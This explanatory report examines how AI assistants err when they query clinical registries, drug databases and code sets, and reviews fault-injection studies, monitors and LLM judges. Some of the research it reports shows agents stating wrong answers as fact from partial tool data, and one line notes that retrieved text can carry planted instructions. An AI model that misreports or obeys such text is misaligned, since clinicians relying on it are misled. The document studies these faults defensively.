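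A live connection to a registry does not correct outdated records. Claude's connector queries the registry directly, and Anthropic notes that the database updates every day, but a record last edited in 2014 still contains 2014 information. An assistant could at least compare a trial's listed status with its completion date and warn the user when they conflict. OpenAI tells users to confirm current openings and eligibility with the study team.

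### Missing results

US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to submit results to the registry within a year of completion. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by this requirement had no results in the registry. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency says that companies often leave out negative results, which makes treatments look more successful than they are. An assistant that accurately summarises every posted result for a drug can therefore still give too favourable a picture of it.

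Most registered studies fall outside the requirement to post results, including Phase 1 drug trials, which mainly test safety in small groups. *Seamless trials in oncology* examined 1,051 early cancer trials and found results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 17.1% of the Phase 1 trials and 55.0% of those that combined Phases 1 and 2. Half of the trials had less than about 17 months of follow-up, so some sponsors may have posted results later.

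Results can also exist outside the registry. In the study of cardiac glycosides, a family of heart drugs that includes digoxin, 90 of 214 completed trials had publications and 27 had uploaded results. No publication was found for another 90. An assistant that relied on the registry alone could miss most of the available results. Two of eight trials that the registry listed as active also had publications, which is not necessarily an error, since researchers sometimes publish their main findings while they continue to follow patients.

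An outdated trial status and missing results sometimes have the same cause. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which 29.5% of trials had not disclosed results four years after completion. Some investigators had deliberately left finished trials marked as ongoing to avoid having to report results.

### What an accurate record can establish

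A correct record may not support the conclusion a user wants to draw from it. OpenAI's help page includes a separate caution for each of the nine sources in its plugin.

| Source | OpenAI's caution |
|---|---|
| PubMed | Review the underlying research before applying it to a clinical question |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Confirm openings and eligibility with the study team |
| DailyMed | Labels still need clinical interpretation |
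| RxNorm | Does not establish dosing, interchangeability or whether an insurer covers the drug |
| openFDA | Does not establish that a product caused an event, or how often the event occurs |
| CMS Coverage | A public policy does not determine one patient's benefits |
| CMS Open Data | Leaves out Medicaid, hospice, dialysis and payments from industry to doctors |
| Medicare Care Compare | Compare only measures with compatible definitions and reporting periods |
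| NPI Registry | A number does not establish a current licence, quality of care or Medicare enrolment |

The caution about openFDA is needed because people can report an adverse event without proof that the drug caused it. Patients and clinicians can report any problem that followed the use of a drug, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. For example, people who take a heart drug usually have heart disease already, so many would have had heart attacks without it.

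The reports cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because that requires the number of people who took the drug. Suppose two drugs each have 500 reports of liver injury, but five million people take the first and 50,000 take the second. If users of both drugs were equally likely to report an injury, the second drug's rate would be 100 times higher. In practice, the likelihood of reporting differs, since many events go unreported and news coverage of a drug can prompt more reports. The 7,618 nausea reports for atenolol that Wang and colleagues used as a test answer therefore cannot be used to estimate a patient's chance of nausea.

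RxNorm's limits come from its purpose, which is to standardise drug names. For levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, it has one generic concept for all tablets of a given strength, whereas the FDA's Orange Book sorts the products into groups and rates them as equivalent only within a group. An assistant that told a pharmacist to swap two products because they share an RxNorm concept would be going beyond the source. RxNorm also records a tablet's strength but not the dose a patient should take.

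Drug labels lag behind the evidence. A new risk reaches the label only after the manufacturer or the FDA judges the evidence strong enough and the manufacturer files a revised text. Generic manufacturers then have to update their labels to match the brand's. Until they do, DailyMed can hold two current labels for the same ingredient, only one of which has the new warning. So even if a label doesn't mention a risk, a study may have found it.

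### Interaction databases

The National Library of Medicine discontinued its drug interaction service on January 2, 2024. The service was part of RxNav, the library's website for browsing RxNorm, and drew on DrugBank and a list of high-priority interactions meant for electronic health records. The library's remaining APIs, listed on its developer site, cover drug names, identifiers and classes, so a connector to RxNorm cannot check whether two drugs are safe together. A model trained on older documentation may still call the discontinued service.

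None of OpenAI's nine apps is an interaction checker, so to check two drugs, an assistant that uses them would have to read the interaction sections of both labels. Labels and interaction databases do not always cover the same pairs. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (Diadkina, 2025) reports that DrugBank had entries for only 1,667 (53.9%) of 3,092 drug pairs taken from FDA labels.

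The 46.1% of pairs missing from DrugBank are not necessarily contradictions between the two sources. The label data show how a patient's total exposure to one drug changes when the patient also takes another, and 46.3% of the records show no change. DrugBank would have little reason to list pairs with no change, which could account for nearly all of the gap. Diadkina does not report how many of the missing pairs had a real effect. The matching also failed for 13.6% of the drug names in the label data, so some missing pairs may be in DrugBank under another name.

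Commercial checkers disagree as well. Diadkina cites a study of prescriptions from pharmacies in Northern Cyprus in which Medscape's checker found more potential interactions than Drugs.com's or Lexicomp's, and the checkers often gave the same interaction different severity ratings. Finding more interactions is not always better, because clinicians who see too many minor warnings start to ignore them. An assistant should therefore name the database it used when it reports an interaction, and especially when it replies "no interaction found".

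### Errors in ChEMBL

Research databases contain errors that are harder for a user to notice. *RUBY* (2026), a technical report from the drug discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, describes an audit of ChEMBL and a similar database, BindingDB. The company wanted clean data to train a model that predicts how strongly a compound acts on a protein. It checked records against the papers and patents they came from, in two steps:

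1. For each experiment, it checked the protein, the experimental conditions, the type of measurement and the units.
2. It then checked up to 15 sampled compounds from each document.

The full collection, which also included screening data from a third database, PubChem, had 5.90 million measurements. Of these, 41.9% passed the review, and the company removed or withheld 8.4%. The 8.4% includes doubtful records that the company could not resolve, and about half of the collection neither passed nor failed, so 8.4% is not an error rate. The auditors could review only records whose source documents were openly accessible, and for 68% of the measurements that passed, they had only an abstract or a supplement to check against.

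One patent reported on 885 compounds that block FLAP, a protein involved in inflammation. Both databases assigned the measurements to flap endonuclease 1, an unrelated enzyme that helps copy and repair DNA, presumably because the names are similar. A chemist who asked an assistant for compounds that act on this enzyme could get hundreds of irrelevant ones, each with a real ChEMBL record as its citation. In another patent, 10 of the 15 sampled records showed an intermediate used to make the tested compound instead of the compound itself.

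Checking one database against the other would not have exposed the FLAP error. *RUBY* points out that such databases can share records and copy one another's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a value is right. Even a correct value needs context. Potency is often measured as the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity, which depends on how the laboratory ran the test. If an assistant ranks compounds by values from different laboratories, the ranking may partly reflect differences in test methods.

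### How a code changes from one year to the next

Code sets have a different problem, because a code that is valid one day can be invalid the next. US diagnosis codes change every October 1 and sometimes again in April, according to CMS's *April 2026 Bi-Annual Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2025). A code must be valid on the date of the visit or, for a hospital stay, the date of discharge. Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) states that there is no grace period.

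Other sources have their own release schedules. RxNorm has a full release every month and smaller ones every week, while the US edition of SNOMED CT comes out in March and September. OHDSI builds the OMOP vocabulary from other organisations' releases, so the vocabulary is usually somewhat behind them.

Until September 30, 2026, for example, the code M72.2 covered both plantar fasciitis, a common cause of heel pain, and Ledderhose disease, in which painful lumps grow in the sole of the foot. CDC's *September 2025 Topic Packet* (2025) describes a request from two podiatrists to separate them, because the conditions have different causes and treatments and the shared code made Ledderhose disease hard to track. The committee that considers such changes had first discussed the topic in March 2024. CMS's *Summary of Changes FY2027 for Inpatient Psychiatric Facility Prospective System* includes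 all six resulting codes.

| Condition | Visit on September 30, 2026 | Visit on October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plantar fasciitis, right foot | M72.2 | M67.A01 |
| Plantar fasciitis, left foot | M72.2 | M67.A02 |
| Plantar fasciitis, foot not specified | M72.2 | M67.A09 |
| Ledderhose disease, right foot | M72.2 | M72.21 |
| Ledderhose disease, left foot | M72.2 | M72.22 |
| Ledderhose disease, foot not specified | M72.2 | M72.20 |

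M72.2 still exists, but only as a heading that is not valid for billing. An assistant looking for a more specific code for a patient with plantar fasciitis in the right foot may choose M72.21 from the codes beneath it. That code is valid and specifies the right foot, but it is for the wrong disease. The correct code is in a different category, so a search for codes beginning with M72 would not find it.

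The split also affects research, because someone who counts cases of M72.2 over several years would see a sudden drop in October 2026 caused by the coding change rather than by a change in patients' health. Including the new codes in the count would restore the total, but it could not separate the two diseases in the older records.

Even the size of the update depends on what counts as a code. Physicians Practice's *New ICD-10 codes for fiscal year 2027 are out* (2026) gave 238 new codes and 21 deletions, rather than 190 and 30. *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, from the coding software company HCC Buddy, helps reconcile the figures. The 238 additions include 48 headings, which leaves 190 billable codes. Fifteen old codes, including M72.2, became headings and can no longer be billed. If 15 of the 21 removed entries were billable, the total number of billable codes lost is 30. An assistant could cite either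 pair of figures accurately and still seem to contradict someone who had looked up the other.

### Local copies

A connector can query the official source each time or search a copy that its operator has stored. *Connectors Overview*, the documentation for six of Claude's healthcare connectors, lists a local database for only one of them, ICD-10. A stored copy works when the official website is down and has no outside limit on requests, but it stays the same until someone replaces it.

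According to Anthropic, the 2026 edition in the ICD-10 connector applied only through September 30, 2026. If the operator had not replaced it by October 1, the connector's validation tool would accept the invalid code M72.2 for a visit that day and reject the correct code, M67.A01, as nonexistent. An assistant that relied on these results would then replace the correct code with the invalid one. Users can check which edition a connector has by validating both codes with it.

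Replacing the old edition with the new one creates the opposite error. A clinic may send a claim in October for a visit in September, and an auditor may review records from years ago. In both cases M72.2 is still correct, but a tool with only the 2027 edition would reject it. A reliable validator therefore needs several editions and the date of the visit or discharge.

Outdated copies occur in practice. When HCC Buddy published its list of the 2027 changes, its lookup tool was still using the April 2026 edition. The company disclosed this and told readers to check which period a result came from. HCUP, a US government project on hospital data, labels its tool for grouping diagnosis codes as valid only through September 2026. Software could read such an expiry date and stop using the tool once the date has passed.

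For some sources, a short delay in updating does little harm. The National Library of Medicine's *Terms Of Service* recommends that developers store replies from its drug-name services for 12 to 24 hours to reduce traffic. The library also offers a version that organisations can install on their own computers, but a hospital that never updated its copy would eventually be unable to identify newly approved drugs.

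### What an empty reply can mean

An empty reply can result from a missing record, an outage or a limit on requests, so OpenAI advises users to check what the source covers, change the search and try again later. Software can sometimes identify the cause. For example, the National Library of Medicine's drug services return error code 429 when a program has sent too many requests. If the connector passes this code on, the model can report that the search failed instead of reporting that the drug is missing.

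An empty field within a record is harder to interpret. If a trial has no posted results, that does not show that the treatment failed. The law may not require results, or the deadline may not have passed. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that monitors overdue trials, adds that sponsors can apply for exemptions and that the registry may take up to 30 days to post results it has received. The delay can be longer in unusual circumstances. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) notes that the 2025 US government shutdown reportedly held up the posting of records.

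Sometimes the information exists but does not reach the assistant. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for tool calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading replies, with no warning to the user. Through ToolUniverse, they tested 15 scientific sources, including ClinicalTrials.gov and the European Union's newer trial register, CTIS. A database of metabolic models, for example, returned an empty field for a model's organism, although its website displayed the organism in search results.

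The researchers confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases. They had designed the cases around suspected faults, so the failure rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the interfaces that the databases provide for other software and 25 in the code that connects those interfaces to the model. The model misread a complete reply in only a few cases, which suggests that a better model alone would not prevent most of the failures.

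A partial reply can mislead users more than an empty one. Singh and colleagues give the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the assistant then presents as the full set. In their tests, the assistant generally reported obvious errors, such as a failed login, but often did not mention that results might be cut off. If a connector returned the total number of matches along with the records, the assistant could at least detect that some were missing.

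## Experiments that inject faults into tools and records

Researchers use fault injection to test how well an assistant copes with faulty replies from a database or connector. They deliberately put a known error into a working system, then check whether the assistant still reaches the right answer. For example, they might make a search time out or return an old record. An audit can detect faulty replies, but it provides little evidence of how well the assistant handles them.

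Only some injected faults produce an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes silent corruptions, in which the tool call succeeds and returns a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about such cases, because the tools usually work throughout the test and testers may not notice when one fails. A researcher who injects a fault knows what went wrong and when, and can run the same task without it. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the fault from the model's general weaknesses. It does not show how often faults occur in practice, because the researcher decides how many to inject. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that such evidence is essential for clinical agents, because people need to be able to detect and correct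 their failures.

The two main medical studies, both from November 2026, tested agents in a simulated hospital system rather than on public databases. Each builds on MedAgentBench, in which an AI agent looks up test results and places orders using the de-identified records of 100 patients. Most of the injected faults could also affect an assistant that only searches registries and drug databases.

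### Six kinds of fault

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected six kinds of fault into this system. The last column of the table suggests the closest equivalent to each for a read-only public database.

| Fault | In the simulated hospital | In a public database |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects the search field "patient" because it now expects "subject" | A registry renames a search field |
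| Transient failure | The server returns a temporary error | The same |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The reply contains an old test result | The reply contains an old drug label, or only the first page of trials |
| Patient mismatch | The reply contains another patient's results | The reply describes a different drug or trial |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result disagrees with the final one | A stored copy disagrees with the official record |
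| Ambiguous write | The server times out, and the agent cannot tell whether it saved the order | None, because the assistant cannot write |

Some of these faults already occur without being injected. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, a ClinicalTrials.gov tool reported success but returned an empty outcomes field, without the "No Results Posted" notice that the website displays. The agent also misjudged whether it had all the results from the European register, because they came in pages.

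*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* describes an experiment by Klang and colleagues in which clinical agents almost never noticed the mismatch when one digit of a patient's record number was changed. An assistant could similarly miss a wrong digit in a trial's NCT number.

All these faults are accidental, but retrieved text can also contain misleading instructions, so an assistant must treat it as untrusted data. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* raises this concern about clinical guidelines.

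### How often the agents failed

Zhan and colleagues count a run as a safe success if the answer is correct and the agent has made every required change to the record and no forbidden ones. Suppose the task is to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if the level is low. If it is low, an agent that reports the level correctly but never places the order fails. An agent that places the order twice also fails, because the duplicate is a forbidden change, which the researchers call an unsafe state. A missing order does not count as an unsafe state. For an assistant that can only read, a safe success is a correct answer.

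The researchers tested eight open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of nine configurations. Each configuration attempted 255 tasks without faults and 806 task-fault combinations. On the tasks that a configuration had solved without faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault. These rates include runs in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so the failure rate may be higher when the fault is triggered.

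### MedGuard's checks

The researchers also built MedGuard, software that sits between an agent and its tools. It has a response to each kind of fault:

1. **Interface drift.** If the server rejects a search field, MedGuard looks up the current name in the server's public documentation and corrects the request.
2. **Transient failure.** It repeats a failed read a limited number of times.
3. **Stale or incomplete evidence.** It requests the results again from the authoritative source and fetches any further pages.
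4. **Patient mismatch.** It compares the patient named in each result with the patient in the request. If they differ, it reads the right patient's record again.
5. **Conflicting sources.** It checks where each result came from and keeps only those that the authoritative record marks as final, amended or corrected.
6. **Ambiguous write.** It lists equivalent records before the write and again after the timeout. One new record means that the write succeeded. If there is no new record, MedGuard repeats the write once. If there are several, it treats the outcome as unresolved.

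The last check prevents the common error of assuming that a write failed because no confirmation arrived. Zhan and colleagues ran 60 tests in which the server saved the record but the confirmation never reached the agent. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created 51 duplicate records with an ordinary retry rule, five with no rule and none with MedGuard.

MedGuard raised the rate of safe success under faults for all nine configurations. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of runs that were safe successes.

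| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on tasks solved without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 87.8 | 44.8 | 88.6 | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 52.9 | 22.8 | 43.4 | 44.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 29.5 | 52.6 | 41.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 32.5 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2 | 47.5 | 75.6 | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 51.2 | 75.9 | 20.4 points |
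| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 20.2 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0 | 25.3 | 32.6 | 13.7 points |

The gains in the last column, which range from 13.7 to 46.6 points, cover only the tasks that the model could solve without injected faults. The researchers calculated the change in success rate across each task's faults, then averaged over tasks. For example, an agent that overcame one of a task's four faults without MedGuard and three with it would gain 50 points on that task. Llama's figure comes from only 34 tasks.

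Five configurations did slightly better with both faults and MedGuard than with neither. This could be because the two percentages weight the tasks differently, but MedGuard may also correct some of the agents' ordinary mistakes. If it does, not all of the gain is recovery from faults.

MedGuard's automatic actions seem to matter more than the information it gathers. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers gave some agents a written checklist for verifying records and gave others the verified records but left them to decide what to do with them. With gpt-oss-20b, safe success under faults was 70.0% with no help, 69.4% with the checklist, 71.0% with the verified records and 92.2% with MedGuard. MedGuard also clearly beat the checklist with Qwen3.5 and Ministral, but not with Llama.

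The test conditions favoured MedGuard because the same team designed the faults and the checks, and because the simulated hospital always held a trustworthy record that MedGuard could reread. A public registry may not have one, and rereading an outdated record returns the same outdated information.

### Where MedGuard failed or made matters worse

MedGuard made some agents safer and others less safe. Each configuration had 202 runs with a fault in a task that required an action. Unsafe states fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. They also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the configuration with the largest gain in safe success. The increases may occur because an agent that gets past a fault can then take a wrong action.

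In a further set of tasks, however, which used records from another source, Qwen3.5's unsafe states fell from 12 to none in 435 runs, but its successes fell from 481 to 297 in 732. Based on the logs, MedGuard appears to have replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. The model then lacked the information it needed to correct its request and kept repeating it.

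MedGuard's check on ambiguous writes failed in two situations. In the first, called delayed visibility, the server had saved a record but did not yet show it in searches. MedGuard writes again when it finds no new record, which is the wrong action here. All four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 runs. In the second, another program added an equivalent record at the same time, so a new record no longer proved that the agent's own write had succeeded. With MedGuard, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, up from 3 without it.

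A read-only test is closer to what a connector does. It combined each of 100 questions about the records of 45 de-identified patients with five faults, for 500 runs per model. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 89 runs on its own, 108 with the checklist and 130 with MedGuard. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 133, 175 and 187. Ministral and Llama showed no clear gain. None of the four models did clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist, so the advantage of automatic checks is much less certain for lookups than for tasks that change a record. Even without faults, the models could answer only a small share of the questions, which makes any benefit hard to measure.

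### Whether stronger models recover better

The models in these experiments had at most about 20 billion parameters and are much weaker than the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tested stronger models outside medicine, and the results depend heavily on whether the fault produces an error message.

Strong models can recover well from visible errors. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for software projects, by injecting faults such as rate limits and temporary server errors. In later experiments, OpenAI's Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible. The tasks were otherwise easy, because the prompt supplied the text the agents had to write. Advice on how to recover sometimes lowered the success rate. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 7.9 percentage points less often with a list of unfinished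 steps than with a neutral reminder.

Models do much worse when a fault looks like a normal reply. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine kinds of fault into agents' work with files, databases and web services. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave the correct answer in 62.9% of the faulty runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 19.0%. DeepSeek-V4 stated a wrong answer as fact in 5.5% of the faulty runs, but this rose to 27.2% when a tool returned only part of the data.

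The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Across the four models tested, agents gave wrong answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data and 15.3% of runs in which the system denied access. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An assistant that receives only the first page of a trial search could make the same mistake.

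Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the reply. Agents answered wrongly in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty reply and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. This supports the case for connectors that report failed searches explicitly. Prompting agents to admit when data were missing reduced wrong answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data, where an agent must first notice that something is missing.

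### Filters that the database ignores

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for public databases in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 research databases, and 11 returned an apparently normal reply to at least one. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large. Some dropped a filter containing a typo, and others returned fewer records than requested.

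The researchers reproduced such faults in a test catalogue with known answers. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which were much stronger, did so in 70.2%. The small difference suggests that general ability gives little protection against this fault, although OpenAI has since released better models. The test was harder than many real searches because the catalogue returned only a total. With ClinicalTrials.gov, an assistant could open some of the records and see that they did not match the filter.

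Software can detect an ignored filter with two extra searches. The number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that do not, must equal the number without the condition:

N(drug and recruiting) + N(drug and not recruiting) = N(drug)

Suppose a registry has 400 trials of a drug, of which 60 are recruiting. A search for recruiting trials should return 60 and a search for the rest should return 340, which add up to 400. If the status filter has no effect, both searches return 400, for a sum of 800. The check needs no answer key, but it cannot detect an outdated status in the registry, since the numbers would still add up.

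The models often used the count even when they had detected the fault. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs in which the seven open models reported a wrong count.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong counts |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count from the model | 1.7% |

In an earlier version of the warning condition, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing models to give no answer led to error rates from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for every open model, and it reduced the GPT-5.6 models' wrong answers to 0.5%. However, the assistant then usually gives no answer instead of finding the right one. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, the system answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong.

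Dip and colleagues also tried the method on nine live databases, including ChEMBL, after changing the name of one filter in the documentation that the agents received. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. A simpler rule, which rejected any request that used a search field missing from the database's published list, did equally well, at 21.0%. A connector's developer could add this rule without any extra searches.

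Agents in biology also sometimes notice a problem and carry on. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), an agent recognised corrupted input files in seven of ten tasks, but in one of those seven it continued the analysis until a later tool failed.

### Helping an agent find another route

Withholding a bad reply prevents a wrong answer but doesn't give a pharmacist the right one. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested recovery on 1,106 tasks in which a correct answer was always possible. An agent might have to retry a call, use another tool or compare sources. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

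Tian and colleagues then took 200 of the tasks and gave five models a second chance at those they had failed. A short description of the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten more rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. In many cases, the models evidently could work around the fault but had not worked out what was wrong. A connector that reports "status filter not recognised" is therefore likely to help more than one that only lets the model try again.

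Telling an agent which other tools it can use can also help it recover from a fault. *When Tools Fail* (2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark in which hidden faults reduced recovery by about 37% compared with explicit errors. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used ToolMaze to test automatic warnings about suspicious replies, such as a negative price. Each warning listed other tools that the agent could use. The share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list. For a question about a drug label, a similar warning would suggest DailyMed when openFDA returns an incomplete record.

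Recovery becomes harder after an agent has used a faulty reply. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, gave an agent a file of incorrect predictions about which compounds block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat. The errors changed 39 of the agent's decisions about which compounds to test. Replacing the file with a correct one reversed none of them, because the wrong values remained in the text the agent was working from. Returning the agent to its state before it read the file and then giving it verified values reversed all 39. A user who learns that a lookup returned bad data may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to ask the assistant to check again.

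### Whether another model can catch the errors

Developers often use a second model to judge an agent's work because it can check far more runs than human reviewers can. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how well this works by injecting errors into the agent's actions and reports. The study took 193 correct runs from MedAgentBench and made 416 altered copies, each with one of eight types of error. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

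A judge's detection rate can mislead, because a judge that flags every run catches every error. Ghafouri therefore measured paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct run, and n is the total number of pairs. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs and flags only the faulty run in 30, only the correct run in 10, both in 40 and neither in 20. It has flagged 70 of the 100 faulty runs but also 50 of the 100 correct ones, so its paired discrimination is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.20. The score would be 1 if the judge flagged only the faulty run in every pair, and 0 if it flagged every run.

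Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges could see. The table gives the judges' average results under instructions to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, error left the answer unchanged | Δ, error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Answer, calls and tool replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
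| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, because they received the same text with and without the error. They did no better when the error changed the answer, since they had no record to compare it with. Showing judges the tool replies helped most with false alarms and with answers that misreported a value. For misreported values, it raised paired discrimination by 0.64.

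The agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it reduced discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Some judges also gave a verdict of "safe" even though they had noticed that the reported value contradicted the record. They acknowledged the contradiction in nine of the 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed.

### Adding a rule-based checker

Ghafouri also tested a program that applied fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory result before certain orders. The judges and the program had different weaknesses. The table gives the percentage of errors that each detected, using the majority vote of the six judges as their result.

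| Error | Faulty runs | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Action contradicts the test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test result not looked up | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
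| Wrong but valid code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together they detected 97%. The benchmark's own grader did not check for a required lookup, so it had accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped it.

Several of these errors, including misreported values and wrong but valid codes, could also occur with a read-only connector. Misreported values were the hardest for the judges to catch, although a program can often check a number in an answer against the connector's reply. The rules caught no wrong codes, but the judges could compare a code's meaning with the request.

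The 97% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Each altered run contained a single error, and Ghafouri had selected the correct runs partly because they passed the rule-based checker. The checker therefore could not wrongly flag any of them, and the test does not measure how often it would flag other correct runs.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the errors and flagged nearly 3% of the correct runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs contained errors, it would catch about 85 of the 100 errors and flag about 257 correct runs, so only a quarter of its warnings would be genuine. If 5% of the runs contained errors, 63% would be.

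Medical training did not make a judge more reliable. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3, had a lower overall score and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only from 0.81 to 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

Greater general ability may not be enough either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested newer models as code reviewers and scored them on a similar measure, the share of wrong code they rejected minus the share of correct code they rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23.0% of the wrong code and 7.8% of the correct code, for a score of 0.15. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong code but also 58.4% of the correct code, for a score of 0.01. Code review differs from checking an answer against a medical record, so these scores do not predict how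 the same models would judge a drug lookup.

A judge that reads the tool replies also depends on those replies being right. In Ghafouri's study, the record was correct and the agent made the error. Kaynar and colleagues tested the harder case, where the replies themselves can be faulty, using a monitor that combined Claude Sonnet 4.6 with programmed checks. The monitor reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall. When tools returned partial data, it reduced them only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the answers agreed with the data the agents had received. In the experiment on ignored filters, a judge that could block answers still left 70.8% of the counts wrong. This fell to 6.1% when Dip and colleagues also gave the judge the results of the extra searches.

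## Evaluations of systems in use

To learn how often a released product answers ordinary questions badly, a hospital has to rely mostly on figures from the companies that sell these products. Fault-injection experiments do not measure this. OpenAI has published several sets of figures, one of which covers answers drawn from official databases through connectors.

### OpenAI's September 2026 figures

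OpenAI released its Healthcare Public Data plugin together with a connection to Epic, a system that many American hospitals use for patient records. The Epic connection is read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Physicians evaluated answers from patient records in one test and answers from public databases in another.

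The test on patient records covered 27 uses, including preparing for a visit, reviewing medication, calculating risk scores and writing patient education materials. OpenAI reports that, across 4,363 ratings, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) adds that medication history and safety review scored lowest, while many other uses scored 100%.

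In the test on public databases, physicians rated the accuracy of hundreds of answers over two rounds. The questions drew on DailyMed, PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, RxNorm and Medicare's coverage policies. Answers to the DailyMed questions scored highest, and answers to the Medicare coverage questions scored lowest.

| What physicians rated | Number | Result | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, all 27 uses | 4,363 ratings | 99.1% safe | About 39 |
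| Medication history and safety review | 284 tasks | 97.9% safe | 6 |
| DailyMed answers | Not published | 98.6% "good" or better | 14 per 1,000 |
| Medicare coverage answers | Not published | 93.2% "good" or better | 68 per 1,000 |

If each task received one rating, medication review made up 6.5% of the ratings and about 15% of the failures. This adds only weak support to the other evidence that drug questions are hard, because medication review would have had two or three failures even at the overall rate of 0.9%, and one of the 27 uses could easily do this much worse than average by chance.

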